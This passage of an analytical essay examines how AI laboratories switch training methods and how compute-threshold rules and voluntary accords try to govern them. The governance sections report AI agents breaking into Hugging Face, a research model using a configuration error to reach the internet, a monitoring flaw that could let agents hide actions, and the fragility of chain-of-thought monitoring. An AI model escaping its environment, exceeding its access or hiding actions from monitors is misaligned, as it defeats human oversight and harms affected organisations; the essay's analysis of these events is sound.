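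Rivals can also learn from a product by studying its answers to work out how its developers trained it, or by training their own model on those answers. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's claim that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. They would expect a company that learns from the leaders in this way to need fewer experiments and so spend a larger share of its budget on final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. With three companies and such uncertain estimates, the comparison cannot settle how much copying saves.

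Methods may also spread between laboratories through contractors that sell environments for reinforcement learning. A contractor that learns from one laboratory what makes a useful training task can apply that knowledge when it works for another. Contracts may forbid reselling the tasks, but it is harder to prevent the contractor from reusing its general skill in writing and checking them. Buying environments also lets a laboratory begin a new kind of training before it has hired its own specialists.

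### A known possibility and a published method

OpenAI released o1-preview without explaining how it worked. In a comment Willison (2024) recorded on launch day, OpenAI's Jason Wei called the smaller o1-mini's mathematics score hard to believe but said he could not "spill the secret". OpenAI hid the model's chains of thought partly for competitive reasons, and Brown compared this to keeping a model's weights private.

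But rivals could see from the announcement that the approach worked. A laboratory already running a similar project now had a strong reason to give it more chips.

DeepSeek's report on R1 described the algorithm, the rewards and the training stages. It also covered approaches that had not worked well for DeepSeek, including searching through partial solutions and rewarding each intermediate step. A reader could avoid months of experiments on those ideas, or at least start with the method that had worked.

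Adoption lags are hard to interpret as a measure of the value of publication. xAI and Anthropic released reasoning models 28 and 35 days after R1, which is probably too soon for either to have depended on DeepSeek's report. Mistral's Magistral, released 141 days after R1, is a clearer case of adoption because it used a modified version of DeepSeek's GRPO algorithm. Z.ai took a similar time, about four and a half months, to release a model with DeepSeek's published sparse attention.

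These lags are longer than the 69 days between o1-preview and DeepSeek's first preview, but they do not show that publication slows adoption. DeepSeek had already developed GRPO before o1-preview appeared, and a reasoning model can start from existing weights, whereas Z.ai had to put a new attention mechanism into a large model. Publication affected what followers built and who could follow more than how quickly they followed. Each laboratory had to find its own recipe after o1, but Z.ai could use the attention mechanism DeepSeek had published, and even a small team could fine-tune a model on R1's outputs.

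### Meta after Llama 4

Meta had money, chips and access to the published methods, but it took much longer to switch. It released Llama 4 without a reasoning version in April 2025, although DeepSeek had already made reasoning models from Meta's own Llama weights.

Meta had also announced Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, while it was still in training. In May 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had delayed it because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. The next month Meta invested about $14 billion in Scale AI, a supplier of training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. It then put him in charge of a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, which combined its AI teams. The lab's chief scientist was Shengjia Zhao, one of the 21 foundational contributors to o1, so Meta could learn how OpenAI had built o1 from someone who had worked on it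 as well as from papers.

Meta's new organisation released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, Axios reported. That was a year after Llama 4 and nearly nineteen months after o1-preview. Meta's delay was therefore several times the typical lag for reasoning models, even though the company could have bought almost anything a switch requires.

It is unclear how much of the year the reorganisation itself took up, and Meta has not published an account as detailed as the one from o1's developers. New teams need time to agree on software and plans, but Meta may also have chosen to start again with a better base model. The case suggests that the relevant skills and a workable organisation can be harder to replace than a training algorithm. It also shows that median lags describe the laboratories that succeeded in following, and can leave out how long a failed attempt takes to correct.

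### Competition as a cause of speed and sameness

Competition explains much of the speed with which laboratories switch methods. Transformer describes OpenAI as under intense pressure to release a better model in the summer of 2025. OpenAI could have waited about a year for enough chips to scale up pretraining, but a rival might have taken its customers by then. It therefore relied on reasoning training for GPT-5, because that method was ready.

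Jerry Tworek, who led the o1 work, thinks the same pressure makes laboratories too similar. In an interview reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, he argued that they all improve the same transformer technology and sell products that most users cannot tell apart. The laboratories have to show constant progress to keep customers and justify the cost of their chips. Separate teams with fixed responsibilities make it hard to pursue an idea that belongs to none of them. High pay also leads researchers who might lose it to prefer projects likely to succeed soon.

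Tworek left OpenAI to do research that he said was hard to do there, and he now runs a company looking for different methods, so he has an interest in this argument. But *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* (Criddle, 2026) reports similar accounts from ten current and former employees, who said the company had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. The o1 project had needed years of support before it produced anything to sell. If OpenAI has become less willing to support such projects for that long, it may switch quickly to methods others have shown to work while finding fewer of its own.

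Some evidence counts against the strongest version of the complaint. OpenAI hired Shazeer to lead research on architectures, which would make little sense if the company had no interest in changing them. Competing developers have also tried very different attention designs. These experiments are fairly cheap, however, because a developer can test a new attention layer in a small model and put it into the next release. Competition seems to encourage exploration when results come within months, and to discourage it when a company would have to accept worse products for several years.

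Similarly, the spread of methods lets a laboratory recover from a wrong choice by copying a better one, but it also reduces the reward for being different. If rivals can reproduce a discovery in five months, the laboratory that made it funds all the failed experiments and has little time to benefit before others catch up. This may be one reason OpenAI kept o1's method secret.

### AI help with research

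Language models now do part of the work of switching methods. In 2024 Lightman mentioned that o1 had already written a couple of changes to OpenAI's code. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged that May. In September Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and nobody outside the company has confirmed them.

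But Anthropic also reported that September that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration. This is compatible with the share of AI-written code, because writing code is only part of a project. If it takes up a fraction *f* of the time and AI makes it *s* times faster, the whole project becomes faster by

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *f* + *f* ÷ *s*)

If writing code takes 40 percent of a project's time and becomes five times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1.47. Even if writing code took no time, the project would speed up by a factor of only 1.67. To double the pace, AI has to speed up more than half of the work, including tasks such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. AI cannot easily shorten a training run that needs thousands of chips for weeks, and if researchers think of experiments faster, more experiments may have to wait for the same chips.

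AI help could speed up the adoption of known methods more than the discovery of new ones. When a laboratory adopts a known method, much of the remaining work is rewriting kernels, adapting the software that serves the model and converting data. Programmers can test the result against the old version, so they can catch many of the AI's mistakes with little effort. A new research idea has no old version to compare with, and the only convincing test may be a large training run.

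## What the seven cases have in common and where they differ

Laboratories adopted some methods within months and others only after years, while a few parts of the technology hardly changed. The table lists the four cases of change first, then the three cases of persistence, although developers changed something even in those three.

| Case and layer | What changed | Adoption lag | Switching cost | Reversal | What stayed |
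|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning (training stages) | Models train on their own attempts at checkable problems | Median of 158 days | Problems, environments, training software | None known | Pretrained model, architecture, chips |
| Inference-time compute (use) | Longer answers, more attempts, better harnesses | The same, since reasoning models brought it | Settings and harness, plus chip time for every answer | Possible at every question | Weights |
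| Mixture of experts (architecture) | Each token uses a small share of the parameters | About 3.5 years from GShard to Mixtral | New pretraining run, routing software, more memory | Partial, at Mistral | Attention, training rule, chips |
| Attention (architecture) | Sparse, linear and hybrid designs | About 4.5 months for DeepSeek's sparse attention | Kernels and serving software, plus a new pretraining run or a conversion | MiniMax | Some way to look up earlier tokens |
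| Gradient descent (training rule) | The optimiser, from AdamW to Muon | Under 6 months | Training code and some settings | None known | Backpropagation |
| Transformer (architecture) | Looped layers in one developer's flagship | 125 days from Nanbeige4.2-3B to GLM-5.4 | Converting a trained model; far more for designs without a transformer | None known | Attention and feed-forward layers |
| Accelerators (chips) | Number formats, links between chips, some vendors | 2 to 3 years to develop a chip | Chips, kernels, sometimes buildings | DeepSeek reportedly went back from Huawei to Nvidia for training | Parallel matrix multiplication |

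For accelerators, the table gives development time instead of an adoption lag, because no leading laboratory has replaced the basic type of chip.

### What the quick changes share

Reasoning training, sparse attention, Muon and looping typically spread from one developer to another in less than six months. All four run on chips that laboratories already had, still use gradient descent for training, and let researchers start with small models. Every quick change in the table meets all three conditions, so each condition may be necessary for speed.

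These three conditions are not sufficient, though. Looping met all of them in 2018 and took eight years to reach a flagship model. Text diffusion meets them too, but companies still sell it mainly in fast, fairly small models. Mixture-of-experts transformers ran on Google's existing chips in 2020, long before Mixtral. When adoption was quick, followers could usually copy a method that already worked in a capable language model. Even this may not be enough, as Meta's long delay with reasoning models shows.

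The condition about gradient descent is hard to test because nobody has trained a flagship model without it. These cases therefore cannot show whether doing so would take months or decades.

Reversals are more common than the table suggests if changes to smaller parts of a model are counted. Raschka, in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, notes that Mistral used sliding-window attention in earlier models and then apparently dropped it. He also describes Mistral 3 Large, from December 2025, as the company's first mixture of experts since Mixtral. Alibaba's Qwen team removed the shared expert in Qwen3 and restored it in Qwen3-Next. Junyang Lin, one of the developers, told Raschka that the shared expert had not helped enough and might have slowed inference, but said he had no straight answer. The Qwen team was not locked into either choice, since it could drop the component for such modest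 reasons and later restore it.

### Two readings of the record

On one reading, the field is flexible because its main source of improvement changed within months. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) counts at least four paradigm changes in eight years. It starts with BERT, a 2018 Google model that developers fine-tuned separately for each task. Developers then moved to prompting large pretrained models with a few examples, then to training on instructions and human feedback, and then to reasoning models and agents. This list contains four changes only if reasoning models and agents are counted separately.

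There is better evidence in measurements of capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one scale by assuming that a score depends on the gap between a model's capability *C* and a benchmark's difficulty *D*:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*α* × (*C* − *D*)))

Here *α* sets how steeply the score rises, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. Overlaps between the benchmarks allow comparisons between models that were never tested on the same one. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's large investment in pretraining, has a capability of 2.09, below both o1-mini (2.16) and o1 (2.28). Every model in the study that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

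The timing is weaker evidence that reasoning models sped up progress. Frontier capability rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 units a year afterward, but o1-preview came out five months after that change. The method used to detect the change also found an acceleration in 38 percent of simulations that had no acceleration. Reasoning models clearly became the most capable models, but something else may have started the acceleration, if there was one.

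The other reading is that laboratories made adjustments inside one paradigm. Raschka compares GPT-2, from 2019, with DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 and finds them still "structurally similar". Developers have changed how models encode positions, how attention heads share keys and values, and which activation function the feed-forward layers use. He asks whether they are just polishing the same foundations. But he last updated the comparison in April 2026, before linear attention was used in most of Kimi K3's attention layers and looping was introduced in GLM-5.4. The similarity is probably somewhat weaker now.

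In Dosi's terms, the disagreement is over whether the field changed its paradigm or moved quickly along a trajectory. Both descriptions fit 2024 to 2026, but they lead to different predictions. Suppose a start-up's model used no transformer, or was trained without backpropagation, and clearly outperformed the leading models. If the field is flexible even about its paradigm, the large laboratories should have their own versions within about a year. If it is flexible only within the paradigm, adoption should take several years, because software, skills and perhaps chips would have to change, and newcomers might overtake the established laboratories.

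The two readings also make different predictions about a slowdown. Larger models, more reinforcement learning and longer answers all depend on the same foundations. If they stopped improving results at about the same time, the continuity reading predicts several years of slow progress, while the flexible reading predicts that laboratories would soon find another source of gains. Neither situation has occurred yet.

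### Earlier shifts in language processing

Earlier changes of method in language processing were more fundamental. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 researchers about the history of their field. Many recalled the "statistical revolution" of the late twentieth century, when models estimated from data replaced handwritten rules. Around 2015, deep learning largely replaced other kinds of machine learning, and transformers then replaced most other neural networks. Fishman and Hancox-Li call these last two changes waves of unification, because each left researchers using fewer methods.

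These shifts made many existing skills less useful. One interviewee described colleagues from linguistics departments who left because the focus on machine learning alienated them. Reasoning training had no comparable effect, since the people who trained earlier language models could apply most of what they knew.

The interviewees also described a cycle. After an important paper, researchers apply the new method to every task they can find. Once the easy gains run out, they study its flaws and try other designs, until one of these starts the cycle again. The interviewees disagreed about whether scaling up counted as exploration, much as people disagree about the method changes of 2024 to 2026. Some called it a reliable recipe that anyone with enough chips could follow, while a minority considered it real exploration because it took difficult engineering and produced surprising abilities.

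Several interviewees thought the current cycle had concentrated the field more than earlier ones. They blamed shared software that makes some methods much easier to implement than others, and reviewers who favour incremental work. More than two thirds of the interviewees worked in universities, so the complaint about reviewers may matter less inside companies.

### Where the efficiency gains came from

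Counting changes does not show how much each one contributed, so researchers estimate how much less training compute a new method needs to reach the same performance. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every 8 months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. This is a 2.8-fold improvement each year. Growth in compute contributed even more to progress.

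Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the inventions behind this trend. They took a small modern transformer, replaced individual components with older versions, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the move from the LSTM to the transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate reductions would have given 21.7. Adding published estimates for mixture of experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens brought the total to about 76, while the trend Ho and colleagues found implies about 22,000.

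The gap shrinks if some improvements save more in larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, none above 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest loss, but 29 times as much to reach a lower one. They then extended both curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for training runs in 2023:

total saving ≈ 352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

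The factor of 352 comes from replacing the LSTM with an early transformer, and the factor of 3.7 comes from better scaling. In 2020, OpenAI researchers advised developers to spend most additional compute on more parameters, but DeepMind's Chinchilla study showed in 2022 that parameters and training data should grow equally. The remaining factor of 2.6 covers everything else counted, including mixture of experts. Because the factors multiply, each one's share of the total is a ratio of logarithms. The unrounded total is 3,360, so the transformer's share is log 352 ÷ log 3,360, or 72 percent. The transformer and better scaling together account for 88 percent.

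The measured rate of progress then depends on which architecture is the baseline. In a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that differ only in how much compute developers use for them, the efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year. The advantage over dense transformers stays at a factor of two, so measured against them there is no progress.

If the decomposition is right, one change of architecture in 2017 improved training efficiency more than everything else in the study combined. Much of what looked like constant invention was the benefit of that change increasing as training runs grew. This supports the continuity reading for the years up to 2023, but it also shows that researchers once replaced a core part of the technology and made training much more efficient by doing so.

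The main weakness of Gundlach and colleagues' study is its extrapolation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) criticized an earlier version for extending its results across five orders of magnitude of compute. Few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might also narrow the gap. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gains when Gundlach and colleagues vary the difference between the curves' exponents by 25 percent. However, their study ends in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, so it does not cover most of the changes in the table.

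*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses an extreme example to show what dependence on scale would mean. If *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute, then

capability = (the smaller of *A* and *T*) × *T*

With *T* at 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* further has no effect until compute grows. But the paper suggests that algorithms may favour large scale because developers were scaling up and looked for methods that suited it. In that case, scarce compute might have led them to different methods, and the field would be more adaptable than the decomposition implies.

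### Data, and estimates that disagree

Better training data may explain more of the recent gains than better models. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a September 2026 article, combined training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes by a factor of only 3.7. Every recipe used a transformer, so the smaller gain from recipes fits the small gains that Gundlach and colleagues found for changes after 2017.

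The runs were tiny, however, and large models may be less sensitive to poor data. The article also warns against dismissing the work on models. Much of it, such as mixture of experts and stable training methods, made larger runs possible without saving compute at a given size.

Other estimates of the yearly gain are much higher. Ho and colleagues used their 2025 capability scale to measure how much capability rose with compute within three generations of Meta's Llama models. They attributed the remaining improvement at the frontier to better algorithms and data, and estimated that gain at about sixfold a year. Using only one of the Llama generations would have lowered the estimate to fourfold, while using only another would have raised it to twentyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the highest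 figure, based on the cheapest model to reach each level of capability.

| Estimate | Yearly reduction in compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | 1.6-fold | Small controlled runs, 2019–2025 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | Extrapolated experiments, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2.8-fold | Published test results, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6-fold (1 to 50) | Frontier models on a common scale |
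| Epoch AI | 10-fold (2 to 50) | Best guess, including post-training |
| MIRI | 60-fold | Cheapest model at each level |

Some of the spread comes from measuring different things. With distillation, for example, matching an existing capability takes far fewer resources than reaching it first. Even estimates that agree may not confirm each other, for the same reason. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues alongside a guess of fourfold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and a threefold rate that Gundlach and colleagues inferred from the prices of open-weight models. The figures are close, but the Ho estimate describes pretraining up to 2023, while the Gundlach estimate describes the cost of running models in 2024 and 2025.

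Image recognition provides a rough check on how much the transformer contributed to progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image collection, halved every 9 months. That is close to the rate for language, although convolutional networks dominated image recognition for much of the period. This suggests that a field can improve this quickly without moving from LSTMs to transformers, but the estimate's range of 4 to 25 months is too wide to show much more.

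At the frontier, growth in compute may have mattered more than any of these gains. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models released from October 2022 to March 2025. They estimated how scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, depended on training compute, release period and developer. They attributed 80 to 90 percent of the best models' performance to compute. Technical progress shared across the field made training 7.5 times more efficient, while the top models' compute grew nearly 5,000-fold.

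That growth figure relies on an estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute, which OpenAI has not published. GPT-4.5 is also the best model in their final period, although o1 was already out and ranks higher on Ho and colleagues' scale. The sample therefore seems to miss the leading reasoning models. It is good evidence that scale drove progress before those models, but weak evidence about what has driven progress since.

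### Limits of the evidence

The lags in the table leave out the time it took to invent and improve each method. Raschka traces both sliding-window attention and an early form of linear attention for transformers to 2020. The early linear versions made models less accurate, and he saw none in a leading open-weight model until 2025. Laboratories can switch in five months partly because they have a stock of older ideas. If researchers stopped adding to that stock, adoption could stay quick for years before anyone noticed the shortage.

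Companies also rarely publish accounts of failed switches. MiniMax did explain why it gave up linear attention, but DeepSeek's trouble with Huawei's chips became known through a newspaper. A laboratory that spent a year on a new architecture and then abandoned it would not appear in the table. Many methods may have met all the conditions for a quick change and still failed.

Most of the evidence on architectures and optimisers comes from open-weight models. Their developers can copy each other's published designs, which probably shortens the lags. Outsiders rarely get to examine a closed company's model, but in 2025 xAI released the weights of Grok 2.5, its flagship of the previous year. Raschka found that it was a fairly standard mixture of experts with eight large experts. This is some evidence that closed laboratories use similar designs, but it comes from only one old model.

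Two years is also short compared with earlier cycles. One researcher interviewed by Gururaja and colleagues recalled that the field spent about 20 years improving part-of-speech tagging, which labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. Someone who watched only two years of the statistical period could have seen many new methods without learning whether or how the field would leave statistical models behind.

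Finally, a part that nobody had reason to change may still be easy to change. Fishman and Hancox-Li describe two features of biological nerve cells that standard artificial networks lack. First, biological cells transform each input before adding the inputs together, whereas artificial ones add first and transform the sum. Copying the biological order would often mean changing one line of code, but researchers have had little interest in it because they are not trying to imitate the brain. Second, biological cells communicate in brief pulses. Researchers have proposed networks that do this since the 1990s, but standard chips run them poorly, a serious technical obstacle that the first feature does not face.

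## Whether outsiders can use this flexibility to steer AI

Developers made nearly all the changes described so far because they expected to improve a model, reduce its cost or keep up with a rival. MiniMax went back to full attention because its hybrid-attention model did worse at reasoning, and no regulator or court had asked it to. These changes show how quickly laboratories can switch methods when they want to, but not whether outsiders could make them give up a method they want to keep.

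Steering a technology takes technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*. Flexible methods help only with the technical part. A laboratory could halve the reasoning effort of all its models in an afternoon, but it would need a reason to give customers worse answers than its rivals do. Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge wanted people outside the established firms to have more influence over technology. Flexibility that only established firms can use does little for social control in his sense.

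### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Laboratories then interrupted their own work several times. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning in August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

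In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company suspended training of its most capable models. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and blocked internet access. Reinforcement learning resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI announced this on 23 October, so the public could not object before the restart.

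Stopping was evidently easy technically, but OpenAI decided when to stop, which repairs were sufficient and when to start again. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

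The pauses happened under some outside pressure. OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and some of those organisations might have grounds to sue. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, opened an investigation into several AI companies. It will probably compel executives to testify and hand over documents, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). A federal task force is also considering how existing liability law could apply. These powers deal mainly with harm or deception that has already happened, and they do not let an official decide whether a training run may continue.

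A short pause also takes away much less of a laboratory's lead than a long one. Rivals took a median of 158 days to follow OpenAI's first reasoning model. If a laboratory has a lead of that length, an 11-day pause would use up 7 percent of it, and a six-month pause would use up all of it. Companies may therefore be willing to pause for days or weeks on their own, but for longer only if their competitors do too.

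In February 2026, in line with this incentive, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Six months later it still paused some training environments, but nobody outside Anthropic can now hold it to a general pause.

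The American government has also chosen voluntary commitments. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement to four layers of control. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that each company is to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor and a committee of the board review the results. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

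By early December the signatories had agreed on deadlines, none of which had passed. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they are to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then.

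*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt such arrangements. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Boeing employees did much of the safety certification that the American aviation regulator was supposed to oversee. The paper finds a similar pattern in AI, where laboratories define, carry out and enforce their own safety policies. An outside auditor improves on that, but one hired by the company still depends on it for access and payment. The paper recommends evaluators who have independent funding, can publish their findings and do not need a developer's permission to investigate.

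### Rules written for one method

Fast changes of method also cause problems for binding rules. Several laws use training compute as a threshold for extra scrutiny of models. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, uses 10²⁶ FLOP together with a test of the developer's revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses 10²⁶ FLOP.

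These laws count more than pretraining. European providers must count all computation that contributes directly to changes in a model's weights, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. This includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. California's definition adds later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original training run. In Europe, the inference that produces a model's attempts during reinforcement learning therefore counts, because the developer uses those attempts for training. Neither law counts the computation a finished model uses to answer customers.

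DeepSeek-V3, with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining, shows what this means in practice. The last three rows of the table are hypothetical.

| Model | Countable training compute (FLOP) | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 after pretraining | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| With 5 percent more for reasoning training, roughly as for R1 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| With as much reinforcement learning as pretraining | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
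| With three times as much reinforcement learning as pretraining | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| V3 with 10,000 times as much compute per answer | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

Architecture also affects which models a compute threshold covers. Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is above the European threshold. DeepSeek's V3, a mixture of experts, is below the threshold, although it beat Llama on most of DeepSeek's benchmarks. A threshold that separated strong dense transformers from weak ones can therefore leave a stronger mixture-of-experts model less regulated.

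The European rules do close some gaps. When a developer distills a model into a smaller one, the original's training compute counts toward the smaller model's total, according to Technology's Legal Edge in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). A company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For V3, that threshold would be about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Cursor, which said its post-training used more compute than the base model's pretraining, would be far above a third. A team that fine-tunes an open model on a few hundred thousand reasoning examples would be far below it, even if the model improved a great deal.

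Inference is the largest gap. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites an estimate that ten times more inference can improve a model about as much as 3 to 10 times more pretraining. If that factor is *r* and a developer multiplies inference by *m*, then

equivalent training compute = actual training compute × *r*^(log₁₀ *m*)

In Ord's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP uses 10,000 times as much inference and performs like one trained with 10²⁷. For four tenfold increases in inference to replace a thousandfold increase in training, *r* must be about 5.6. If *r* were 3, the model would perform like one trained with only 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the European threshold but below the American ones. If *r* were 10, it would perform like one trained with 10²⁸.

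The formula also assumes that the gains continue over all four increases. Ord notes that they often level off after a few, although laboratories keep finding ways to postpone this. Cost is another limit, since an answer that normally costs one cent would cost $100. That is too much for a mass-market chatbot, but someone with a few important questions could afford it, including someone who wants help with a weapon.

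*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) concludes that the existing thresholds are useful for a first selection but cannot control what happens after training. The thresholds also do not rise automatically as training runs grow. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that frontier training compute doubles about every six months. At that rate, the largest training runs grow sixteenfold in the two years after legislators choose a threshold. The same paper notes that regulators rely on the companies' own figures and cannot check them independently.

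### The case for keeping compute thresholds

Defenders of training compute thresholds meant them to be a rough guide to danger. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim, 2024) describes them as a trigger for further evaluation of a model, not as the only basis for deciding which rules apply. Developers can estimate compute before training begins, but they can't test for dangerous abilities until a model exists. Thresholds also exempt most small developers. The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" but considers it the most suitable measure for now, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

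Heim also disputes that inference has replaced training. In an interview with Chris Miller, published as ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, he said that the new approach exists alongside the old one, and that larger models tend to be better at step-by-step reasoning. Ord agrees that the most capable models will probably still be those trained with a lot of compute, because they can use extra inference too. A training-compute threshold would then miss some capable models but still cover the strongest.

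Ord considers two ways to adapt the rules. Legislators could add a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, for models trained to use a lot of inference. This would cover V3 once it became R1, but it would make the rules more complex and their boundary less clear. Regulators could instead test what models can do with a generous inference budget. European law already allows the Commission to designate a model based on its capabilities, and developers there can contest the presumption that a model above 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. The European code of practice for the most advanced models also requires developers to take inference into account. According to Ord, California's law would not allow a change to capability-based thresholds.

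Laws differ in flexibility, just as technologies do. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the Commission expects its guidelines to change as the technology does, and the AI Act also lets it amend the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold without new legislation. In California, legislators would have to change the figure in the statute. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which also set compute thresholds. These four would ban training above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Only one sets a separate limit for post-training, 10²³ FLOP. DeepSeek's final R1 run would have been below that limit, at roughly 4 × 10²² FLOP if its chips reached a quarter of their peak speed. Less than a year later, V3.2's post-training used more than a tenth as much compute as its pretraining, which would probably have put it above the limit.

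The stage at which a rule applies can matter as much as what it counts. Ord writes that the European threshold requires oversight only once a developer places a model on the EU market. Ansari cites a legal analysis that the Act also covers most systems companies use internally, but adds that nobody has worked out what this means for inference. The July break-in and the September escape both happened during a laboratory's own testing or research, so a rule that begins with a product's release would have come too late for either.

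Penalties have to outweigh the advantage of ignoring a rule. European fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, and the Commission gained full enforcement powers in August 2026. By Epoch AI's figures, 3 percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue would have been $135 million, about as much as the company spent on research computation in 12 days. The Commission can also demand measures to reduce a risk, and such a demand may influence a laboratory more than a fine of that size.

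### Readable reasoning is not guaranteed

A safety measure can also depend on a property that disappears with the next method. A person or another program can read a reasoning model's chain of thought for signs of cheating or forbidden plans. Laboratories adopted reasoning training because it raised scores, and being able to inspect the reasoning was a side effect. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called it a new and fragile opportunity. The one item Ansari added when adapting a list of hardware controls to cover inference was readable reasoning, because chips have nothing comparable.

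How readable a model's reasoning is depends partly on what developers want. DeepSeek trained R1 to reason more readably than R1-Zero because R1 was a product. Looped models can do more of their reasoning before they write anything. OpenAI has reported lower monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, but that alone does not show whether the architecture is responsible. As long as OpenAI hides the raw chains of thought, outsiders may be unable to see even readable reasoning.

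A laboratory could keep its models' reasoning readable by avoiding some designs. This might be technically simple, but the laboratory alone would bear any loss of performance, while everyone would share the gain in safety. A government could require companies to let auditors read chains of thought, but this would achieve little if models stopped writing down the important steps. It might work better to require developers to measure how well monitors can follow a model's reasoning before and after each change of method, and to publicly report any large decline. That would need an agreed test, and developers would have a reason to train their models to pass it.

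### Chips as a policy lever

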